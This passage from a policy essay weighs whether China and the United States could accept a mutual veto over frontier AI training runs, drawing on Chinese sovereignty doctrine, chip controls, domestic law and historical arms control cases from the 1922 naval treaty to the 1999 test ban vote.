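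Congress might remove that barrier for reasons unrelated to China. If it passed something like Amodei's proposal, a president could agree to consider Chinese objections and stop the runs that seemed dangerous under American law. China would then have influence over American training but no right to block it. This is probably as far as the United States could go without testing constitutional limits.

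A later Congress could reverse even a full veto, because American courts follow a newer statute over an older treaty. The hardware would be harder to undo. If American data centres relied on chips that needed regular messages from Beijing, repealing the law would not keep them running, because no American court could make China keep sending the messages. Opponents in Congress and the AI companies would therefore have good reason to fight the veto before anyone installed the chips.

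## Would China's own doctrine of sovereignty allow it?

A mutual veto would also let an American official stop a Chinese company's training run. Chinese leaders have insisted for seventy years that foreign governments must not interfere in their country's internal affairs. This doctrine condemns limits that one state imposes on another, but it leaves China free to accept limits by treaty. China has done so for chemical weapons and some civilian nuclear plants, though there is no clear case of it letting a rival government decide whether work inside China may proceed. No Chinese official appears to have discussed a mutual veto in public, so Beijing's answer can only be inferred.

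### From the Five Principles to digital sovereignty

China and India wrote the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence into a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. China later added them to the preamble of its constitution.

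Xi Jinping applied the same ideas to the internet. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2015, he said that every country may choose how to develop and regulate its own internet, and should take part in international governance as an equal. This principle is known as cyber sovereignty. China uses it to justify censorship and state control of networks at home.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was the first major Chinese text on governing AI worldwide. Its passage on sovereignty asks suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries they sell to and opposes the use of AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs", but it doesn't address a foreign government that wants to stop a training run. The passage on equality is more relevant. It states that all countries, whatever their size or social system, "should have equal rights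 to develop and use AI", and that nobody should form exclusive groups to obstruct others. The ministry also objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and supports tests for dangerous systems, but much of it is about infrastructure. It urges countries to build data centres and computing capacity faster, which is hard to reconcile with a power to switch them off.

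Two texts from the summer of 2026 are more pointed. In the June white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, China's State Council Information Office (2026) calls sovereign equality "the supreme norm regulating state-to-state relations" and tells major powers not to exploit a position of strength. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). Under the heading of "digital sovereignty", the ministry asserts every country's right to choose its own path in developing AI, and adds that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others". In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), it presented digital sovereignty as a new principle that follows on from cyber sovereignty.

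A country that needs Washington's permission for its largest training runs is not choosing its own path in any ordinary sense. But if China has negotiated and signed the rule, nobody has imposed it unilaterally.

### Interference or consent?

A Chinese official who opposed the veto could argue that training a model in Hangzhou is a domestic matter, and that an American order to stop it would be interference even if China had the same right over training in California. On this view, the veto would violate the Five Principles, which call for mutual non-interference.

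An official who favoured the veto could reply that making binding promises is part of being sovereign, and that states give up some freedom in every treaty. Both countries would hold the same veto, which fits the demand for equal rules better than the current arrangement, in which Washington restricts the chips that China can buy. China already holds a veto in the UN Security Council and doesn't consider that a violation of anyone's sovereignty.

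The comparison with the Security Council is weaker than it looks, because China's veto there protects it from other states' decisions. A mutual veto over training would also let the United States stop a Chinese company's training run. The "consensus-based decision-making" that the ministry recommended in 2023 likewise lets a state prevent new rules from binding it, but doesn't necessarily let it block another state's research.

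Another difficulty with the argument from consent is that China would need to be able to withdraw its consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw with 90 days' notice, and China could presumably insist on a similar clause in an AI treaty. But after leaving the treaty, it could still lose the use of any chips that needed regular American messages to keep working. Beijing might therefore consider a legal promise compatible with sovereignty but not a hardware veto, even if both gave the United States the same rights on paper.

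China has also objected to governance by small groups, and a bilateral veto would involve only two countries. In the July position paper, the ministry wrote that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance. Plan A would have two governments control the world's supply of new AI chips, which would be awkward for a country that presents itself as the voice of developing countries. This objection probably wouldn't rule out an agreement. China is one of five permanent members of the Security Council and seems comfortable with that arrangement. It could also sign a bilateral agreement first and take it to the UN afterwards.

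A Chinese leader could therefore credibly use the doctrine to argue for or against the veto. Its wording leans towards refusal, because nearly every Chinese text on AI treats foreign restrictions as the problem. But a government that wanted the veto could easily describe it as an agreement between equals.

### What China has accepted in arms control

China's behaviour on nuclear weapons is the closest parallel, because there too it has been the smaller power. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join arms talks with the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, answered that China would gladly take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. In August 2025 the ministry again said that expecting China to join three-way disarmament talks was neither reasonable nor realistic.

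The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 320 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, while the American total, including retired warheads, fell from about 5,800 to about 5,200. The American arsenal therefore went from about 18 times the size of China's to less than 9 times while China stayed out of the talks. Forethought estimates that the United States has a tenfold lead in AI compute, and a Chinese official could easily conclude that a country that is behind does better to build first and negotiate later.

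China objected to the nuclear talks mainly because of the difference in the size of the arsenals, not because of sovereignty. That is a reason to expect it to reject an AI agreement that would preserve American superiority, such as a complete freeze. It is a much weaker reason to expect China to reject a veto that covered only runs beyond the present frontier, since China could keep catching up under it. The nuclear record isn't evidence that China would refuse a deal that brought the two sides level.

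In July 2024 China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A mutual veto would require both governments to keep dealing with each other through such disputes. If China suspended its consent to American training runs in the same way, an arms sale could halt training at American laboratories.

China has also resisted American demands for nuclear openness. Chinese officials argue that a state should be transparent about its intentions, for example by promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and that demands to reveal how many weapons it has and where they are favour the stronger side. A small arsenal survives partly because the enemy doesn't know where it all is. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua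 University, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that if AI helps the stronger side find the weaker side's missiles, the weaker side may feel that it must fire them before they are destroyed.

The same argument applies to data centres, though less forcefully. Plan A requires each side to know where the other's chips are, and it deliberately puts new data centres within the other side's reach. A follower would give a stronger rival a list of targets. But large data centres are far harder to hide than missiles, so China would reveal less than in a nuclear inspection.

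China has nevertheless let foreign inspectors in. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections. The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating. When China signed, it declared that states must not abuse these inspections to harm the security of countries that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China has not had to decide whether to accept one.

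China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency is looser. China offers a list of civilian facilities, which excludes its military programme, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The other four recognised nuclear powers have similar arrangements. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol that gives the agency more information.

These cases show that Chinese doctrine allows some foreign officials on Chinese soil. But the inspectors work for international organisations with many members, and they can't order a chemical plant or a reactor to close.

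Trade law comes closer to giving outsiders power over Chinese policy. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, and China abolished them. Two years later, a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled against Chinese claims in the South China Sea. China called the ruling null and void and said it had never accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction, although it had ratified the convention in 1996. So China sometimes obeys trade rulings it dislikes, but it has been much less willing to accept rulings on territory and security. Frontier AI increasingly looks like a security matter to both governments.

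### A world AI body without a brake

Li's proposal became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2026. Its founding agreement shows fairly precisely what kind of global governance China supports. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi called the body an answer to "the call of the Global South". China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organization had 38 founding members by then and that China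 was the first to approve the agreement.

Magliveras, a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article (2026). The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train officials, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. It can start work once three countries ratify the agreement, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

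China cares a great deal about sovereignty, yet it has proposed, signed and ratified an agreement under which other states can overrule it. The members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so if all 38 founders joined and only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 of them could outvote the other 8, and China could be among the 8.

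This gives some support to the view that China can accept equal rules by consent, but the stakes are low. The functions Magliveras lists don't include stopping anyone's research. China is also the host and, with the United States not a member, by far the strongest AI power among the members, so it is unlikely to lose an important vote.

Two experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) doubt that restraint is the organisation's purpose. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European think tank, says the organisation treats AI safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI to countries that lack it. Michael Caster, of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, thinks it will help make Chinese ideas of cyber sovereignty seem normal. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025)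 had described a body in which each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances.

Chinese officials sometimes speak of limits on frontier models. In a speech on cybersecurity published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the speaker called for "appropriate guardrails" in the development of such models, through multilateralism and common rules. A mutual veto would require China to accept a binding limit on what its laboratories may train, let outsiders verify its compliance, and let its main rival decide individual cases. China took the first two steps for chemical weapons, but it has taken none of the three for AI, and the third would be new in any field.

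### Chips and control

Beijing's answer would depend only partly on doctrine. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on American chips, and an American operating licence would restore that dependence in a stronger form.

The US offer to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China has already tested how much foreign control Beijing will tolerate in return for better hardware. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or as many as 750,000 in total. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. The American conditions included testing the chips in the United States and giving the US government a share of the revenue, and the Fudan analysis says they increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. It concludes that China is unlikely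 to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies that it can't control.

The American licensing process may also have delayed the sales, so the missing chips don't prove China refused them. But Beijing had shown the same worry before. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. It mentioned technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch. Plan A would deliberately put one in both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

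China's own chips make a mutual veto harder for it to accept every year. The Fudan analysis puts their share of AI accelerator shipments in China at over 41 per cent in 2025. A government that still needed American chips for everything might accept an American switch in exchange for them. One that could supply itself would be giving Washington a new power over Chinese industry. In return, China would get a switch over a much larger stock of American chips. That would be valuable, but China would have to trust that the switch worked.

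The two forms of veto would also affect Chinese plans very differently. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank quoted by Asia Times (2026), says that the country's advantage comes from using AI in its many factories and has never come from building the largest model. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying likewise describes the Chinese approach as led by applications rather than a bet on ever more capable models. If they are right, a veto on frontier training would leave most of what China wants from AI untouched. A veto on all compute would threaten the factories' use of AI and, even if China had agreed to it, would look much like the attacks on critical infrastructure that the foreign ministry condemned in July.

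China's shortage of chips may be why Zhu and Lu say that the largest models matter less. Werbach (2025), a legal scholar at the Wharton School, recounts in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach also doubts that either country would give up dangerous uses of AI that have military value.

Another fear is that China would be stuck in second place, as it would be under a complete freeze. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of seeking global AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. The narrower veto would not keep China in second place. But an American offer of terms that plainly favoured China would raise the suspicion that the Americans had a model in reserve or a way around the controls.

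The Communist Party would also have to let foreigners see more than it likes. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a full description of a model's training could reveal what the censors had removed. The open research logs in Plan A would be worse for the Party, because foreign companies and researchers could read them too, not just American officials. A veto that relied only on counting chips and measuring electricity would be much less embarrassing.

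### Chinese law

The legal barriers resemble the American ones. Suppose an American official asks for the file on a training run that a Chinese company plans in Inner Mongolia. The State Secrets Law covers science and technology as well as defence, and agencies have wide discretion over what to classify. A 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", unclassified information that could do harm if leaked.

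The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. An American veto office might not count as either, but a cautious company would check with the government first. Data that the government considers important must also pass a security assessment before it leaves the country.

China also controls technology exports. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers the supply of controlled items, including technical data, by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in the sale. It could also add a training method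 that it didn't want Americans to read about.

All this would matter less than the equivalent American law if China's leaders wanted an agreement. Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation as unconstitutional, and the legislature seldom resists the Party. In the November session when it ratified the AI agreement, the legislature also amended 15 laws in a single decision. Beijing could also stop a company without much trouble. In 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start.

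This worries American sceptics, because a government that can stop a laboratory overnight can also tell it to continue in secret. An American company would have a better chance of challenging such an order in court. China could therefore put a veto into effect more easily than the United States could, but it would find it harder to convince the other side that it was complying.

### Chinese views on slowing down

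Beijing has not welcomed American calls to slow AI development. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance. Chinese experts interviewed by Qi (2026) for the state-run Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China.

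The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic, whose chief executive led the September calls, had argued in May for tighter chip controls and an American lead of one to two years. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a company that wants both a slowdown and a bigger lead is worried about safety or about competitors. A mutual veto would at least address part of that complaint, because it would give China the power to slow the Americans down.

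Some Chinese government advisers oppose slowing AI development, no matter who proposes it. Gao Wen directs a major state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding back the technology.

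Other Chinese experts have supported stopping in some circumstances. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They wrote that governments should be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if worrying abilities appeared. Support for a halt therefore exists inside China's advisory circles as well as outside them. But wanting one's own government to be able to halt development is very different from giving Washington that power.

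Chinese diplomats use warmer language when they talk about cooperation. After the September summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). His examples were the dialogue, the channel for reporting incidents and joint work against misuse, none of which would stop a training run.

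The Tsinghua collection shows what well-connected Chinese scholars were willing to recommend when the official talks resumed. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy published it in June, after 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution. The contributors take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and want regular expert talks, better crisis communication and discussion of safety tests. Sun Chenghao adds that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", in which the two countries would run the world's AI together. None of the contributors proposes a pause, a limit on training or a veto.

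Qi Haotian is the most specific about what an incident channel should do. Qi thinks officials should use it to establish whether a dangerous malfunction is real, whether it is spreading and whether somebody has faked the evidence, and leave blame for later. Each side would report when the trouble began, what it affected and what it had done to contain it. Washington might then learn within hours that an AI system in a Chinese data centre had gone wrong, but Beijing would still decide whether to switch it off.

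## Have leading powers accepted equal limits before?

Leading powers have accepted equal limits on weapons several times, usually when the limit left them ahead or when they expected a rival to catch up anyway. There are few cases, however, and one doesn't fit this pattern. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which supporters thought would make an American advantage permanent.

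| Case | Who was ahead | Effect of the limit on the lead | Did the leader expect to stay ahead? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships afloat, the United States in ships being built | Made the two equal and kept both above Japan | Britain had little reason to | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with a monopoly | Would have ended it in stages | For a few years only | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
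| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States in most respects | Mostly left it alone | Yes | Testing moved underground |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, 1969–72 | United States | A ban would have cancelled it | Yes | No ban; Soviet missiles from 1974 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | United States | Disputed | Disputed | Senate refused |

### Leaders that expected to be caught

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. The limit was 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Britain had the largest fleet, but American shipyards were building so many battleships that the US Navy would probably have overtaken it within a few years. Britain, deep in debt after the First World War, accepted equality while it could still get it. The United States gave up its chance to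 have the largest fleet, but Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit this treaty and its 1930 successor with holding back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. A treaty that ranks states depends on the lower-ranked ones continuing to accept their place, and by then Japan's leaders no longer did.

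The United States offered to give up much more in June 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. It would release its knowledge in stages. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first.

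American officials did not expect their nuclear monopoly to last. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had put the American and British lead at three or four years at most. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one. This expectation may help explain the offer, because a country gives up less by trading away a monopoly it expects to lose soon.

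Baruch also insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. That October, according to the news report *United States' Stand*, he said the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto. Unlike a veto over AI training, this one would only have protected a violator from punishment.

The Soviet Union had good reason to want the protection of a veto. In December the commission adopted the plan 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). A government that could expect to lose such votes would have been giving countries friendly to its rivals control over its atomic programme. The Soviet Union may not have wanted a deal on any terms. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* (University of Maryland Digital Archive) notes that Stalin and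 Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The plan therefore never reached the US Senate, which would have had to approve giving up the bomb.

### A ban that let the leader continue

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

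That omission mattered a great deal to the American military. In the spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) had opposed an earlier draft that also covered underground tests. Supporters of the draft claimed that a ban would preserve American technological superiority. The Chiefs replied that the Soviet Union could secretly run underground tests too small for American instruments to detect, and so develop weapons that the United States would have denied itself. Although the United States was ahead overall, the Chiefs also pointed out that the Soviet Union already led in very large bombs, having tested one of about 58 megatons.

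By August the treaty allowed underground testing, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the Chiefs fully supported the decision to seek it. According to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*, he called American nuclear forces "manifestly superior" and said the treaty would maintain that superiority. The Senate debate in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) suggests this view was common. One senator said every committee witness except the physicist Edward Teller believed that the United States was ahead and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. The government had promised to stay ahead through intensive underground testing.

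The United States kept that promise. Most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The National Security Archive argues that the ban helped both superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine. The American lead shrank anyway over the following decade as the Soviet Union built missiles, which the treaty didn't limit.

### A lead that did not last

The closest parallel to the present American position is probably the exclusion of multiple-warhead missiles from the 1972 arms agreement. These missiles release several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States began testing them in 1968, five years before the Soviet Union. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American records to reconstruct how President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, kept them out.

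Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop where they were in 1969. Neither would add missile launchers, build missile defences or test multiple warheads. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so neither country would need inspectors on the other's territory. But once a country had finished testing, only an inspector could tell how many warheads a missile carried, so a ban was practical only until then. Smith's agency also warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, which would mean 3,200 warheads on 400 missiles.

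Nixon forbade Smith to propose the plan. But Congress wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the administration offered one that Kissinger had designed for the Soviets to refuse. It required on-site inspections and would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, which suited the United States because it had nearly finished its tests. The Soviets made a counter-offer without inspections. It would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which suited them because they had not started theirs.

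The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The White House accepted the lower number because American missiles carried more warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700 including submarine missiles. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, described the attraction as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs". Nixon later told the National Security Council that he did not want needed tests slowed just to show good faith.

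Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement even if the Soviets deployed multiple warheads too. The Soviets began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year. In May 1973 Kissinger tried to get the limit that Nixon had refused to seek. He asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, for a freeze that would have let the United States keep multiple warheads on its land-based missiles while the Soviet Union had none. Brezhnev turned it down. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

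In November 1974, President Ford and Soviet leader Brezhnev agreed to equal limits on missiles and bombers. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* reports that each side could have up to 2,400, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The United States had rejected a ban on multiple-warhead missiles when it alone had the technology, but it accepted equal limits on them within a year of the first Soviet deployments.

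Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) more carefully. But Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), thinks everyone involved foresaw the larger arsenals and preferred them to giving up the missiles. Kissinger later defended the decision in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, saying that the administration had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. The first reason is believable, and it means Washington misjudged how long its lead would last. The second is weaker, because Nixon had forbidden his negotiators to raise the subject.

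Still, nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's plan. If a leader offers a ban early, the follower may prefer to catch up first, much as China has refused to join nuclear talks while its arsenal is smaller.

In 1972 the two countries also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them two missile-defence sites. The United States had planned twelve, but the programme had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie, and according to the briefing notes, Congress would not have paid for the full system. As with the battleships in 1922, the United States accepted an equal limit on something it was unlikely to build. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses this treaty to show that governments can pursue disarmament, stability and their own advantage in a single agreement.

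### A favourable limit refused

A leading power may reject an equal limit even when the limit would help it stay ahead. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The United States had by then carried out more tests than all other countries combined, while China had carried out 45. Supporters argued that a ban would preserve the American advantage because rivals could no longer use tests to improve their weapons. The Senate still rejected the treaty 51–48, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

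Opponents disputed that the treaty would preserve the lead. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes two main objections: a rival might get away with small secret tests, and American weapons might become unreliable. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in the weapons would inevitably fall without tests, and he particularly disliked a permanent ban. *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Spring (2001), even lists unilateral nuclear disarmament among the likely results.

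President Clinton's defence secretary and the country's top general answered critics of the nuclear test ban treaty by saying that tests too small to detect would not matter militarily. The president could also withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a crucial weapon. The directors of the three weapons laboratories backed the treaty on condition that Congress fully funded the programme for maintaining weapons without testing them.

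Party politics also hurt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Only four Republicans voted for it, and the Senate scheduled the vote less than two weeks in advance. But testing didn't resume after the Senate rejected the treaty. The United States had stopped in 1992, and President Clinton said it would continue to hold off. The United States was willing to hold off testing but not to promise never to resume, much like the leader in the earlier example that accepts a pause it can leave but rejects a veto.

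### When inspection gets in the way

Fear of losing a lead is only one explanation for failed arms control. Coe and Vaynman note that two rivals could usually save money by agreeing not to build weapons that would cancel each other out, yet they seldom do. They think the usual explanation, that each expects the other to cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. They argue that states refuse because inspectors may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting.

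In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches. Let p be the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, c its cost and G the gain from success. Let d be the chance that the other state detects an attempt that fails, and S the total saving that the agreement creates, all of which it can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside a small discount for waiting, cheating does not pay if

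(p + (1 − p) × d) × S ≥ p × G − c

Suppose an attempt to build the weapon has a 10 per cent chance of success and costs 1, and the agreement saves 20. If success is worth 50, the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least 11 per cent. If success is worth 100, the chance must be at least 39 per cent, so a more decisive weapon requires closer inspection.

But inspections can also be too thorough. If inspectors see too much, their government may do better by attacking or by building weapons aimed at the weaknesses they found. Suppose that happens once the chance of detection exceeds 30 per cent. The agreement that needs 11 per cent is then possible, but the one that needs 39 per cent is not. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat.

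The evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, Britain, France and the United States believed that spies and newspapers would reveal any large warship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, because countries could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military production. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

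In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him, which was reasonable because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

The third period is the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count launchers. In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised they could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing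 the design of permitted missiles.

This is good evidence that the problem is real. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the problem doesn't explain everything, because satellites and radar could have monitored a ban on testing multiple warheads and the United States still refused one. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. However, such a deal requires the follower to agree to stay inferior, and Brezhnev refused to do so in 1973.

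Large data centres would be relatively easy to monitor under an AI agreement because, like battleships, they are hard to hide and slow to build. The computation inside them would be harder to verify, like the number of warheads inside a missile, and inspectors who checked it might learn a laboratory's best methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified AI pause but counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so its results don't account for the harm from exposing secrets.

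### How far the pattern goes

The historical cases suggest that a leading power is more likely to accept an equal limit if the limit preserves its lead. That is not enough, however, because politicians may disagree about whether it does. The cases also suggest that a leader becomes more willing to accept equality when it expects to lose its lead, although the clearest evidence comes from three episodes: Britain in 1922 and the United States in 1946 and 1974. The cases are few and were chosen because they resemble the AI problem, so they cannot show how often leaders refuse equal limits.

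The 1987 missile treaty shows that a leading power can accept much worse terms than this pattern predicts. The Soviet Union had far more intermediate-range missiles than the United States but agreed to an equal limit of zero. It destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and a smaller military burden more than he wanted the missiles.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A limit that made them equal might still have kept both well ahead of everyone else, so comparing only their two arsenals misses a possible motive for the leader to accept it.

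### Control over a rival's research

These agreements limited weapons or tests, but scientists in each country could go on working. None let a rival halt the leader's research at will. The Baruch Plan came closest, since its Authority would have had the sole right to research atomic explosives. But the Authority was to be an international body with its own staff, and the Soviet Union alone could not have used it to stop American work. The Allies restricted and inspected German arms production after the First World War, but they imposed those terms on a country they had defeated.

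Finke (2026) makes a similar distinction in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Under existing agreements, a violation may lead to sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, whereas some AI proposals include a veto built into chips.

The United States once gave Britain a veto over its use of the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The veto covered use rather than research, and Britain was an ally and a partner in the project. When senior members of Congress learned of the secret agreement in 1947, they insisted that Britain give up its veto, and Britain did so in January 1948.

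## Would a smaller lead change the American answer?

With a smaller lead, the United States would have less to give up by accepting a mutual veto, but it would also have less time to react if China secretly broke the agreement.

In the earlier example, a veto on runs beyond 100 let a follower that started at 70 gain 25 points on the leader in a year. A follower that starts at 95 reaches 100 in less than three months, and from then on the leader can block its runs too. The leader also gives up less to get the follower's consent. If the leader's run is worth 100 and the follower's is worth 90, the leader gives up only 5 in an even split, compared with 30 when the follower's runs were worth 40.

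But a follower at 95 could also get ahead with a short secret training run. Roussel and colleagues find that the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level. A smaller lead therefore makes a veto more attractive only if the leader can detect a breach and respond in time.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

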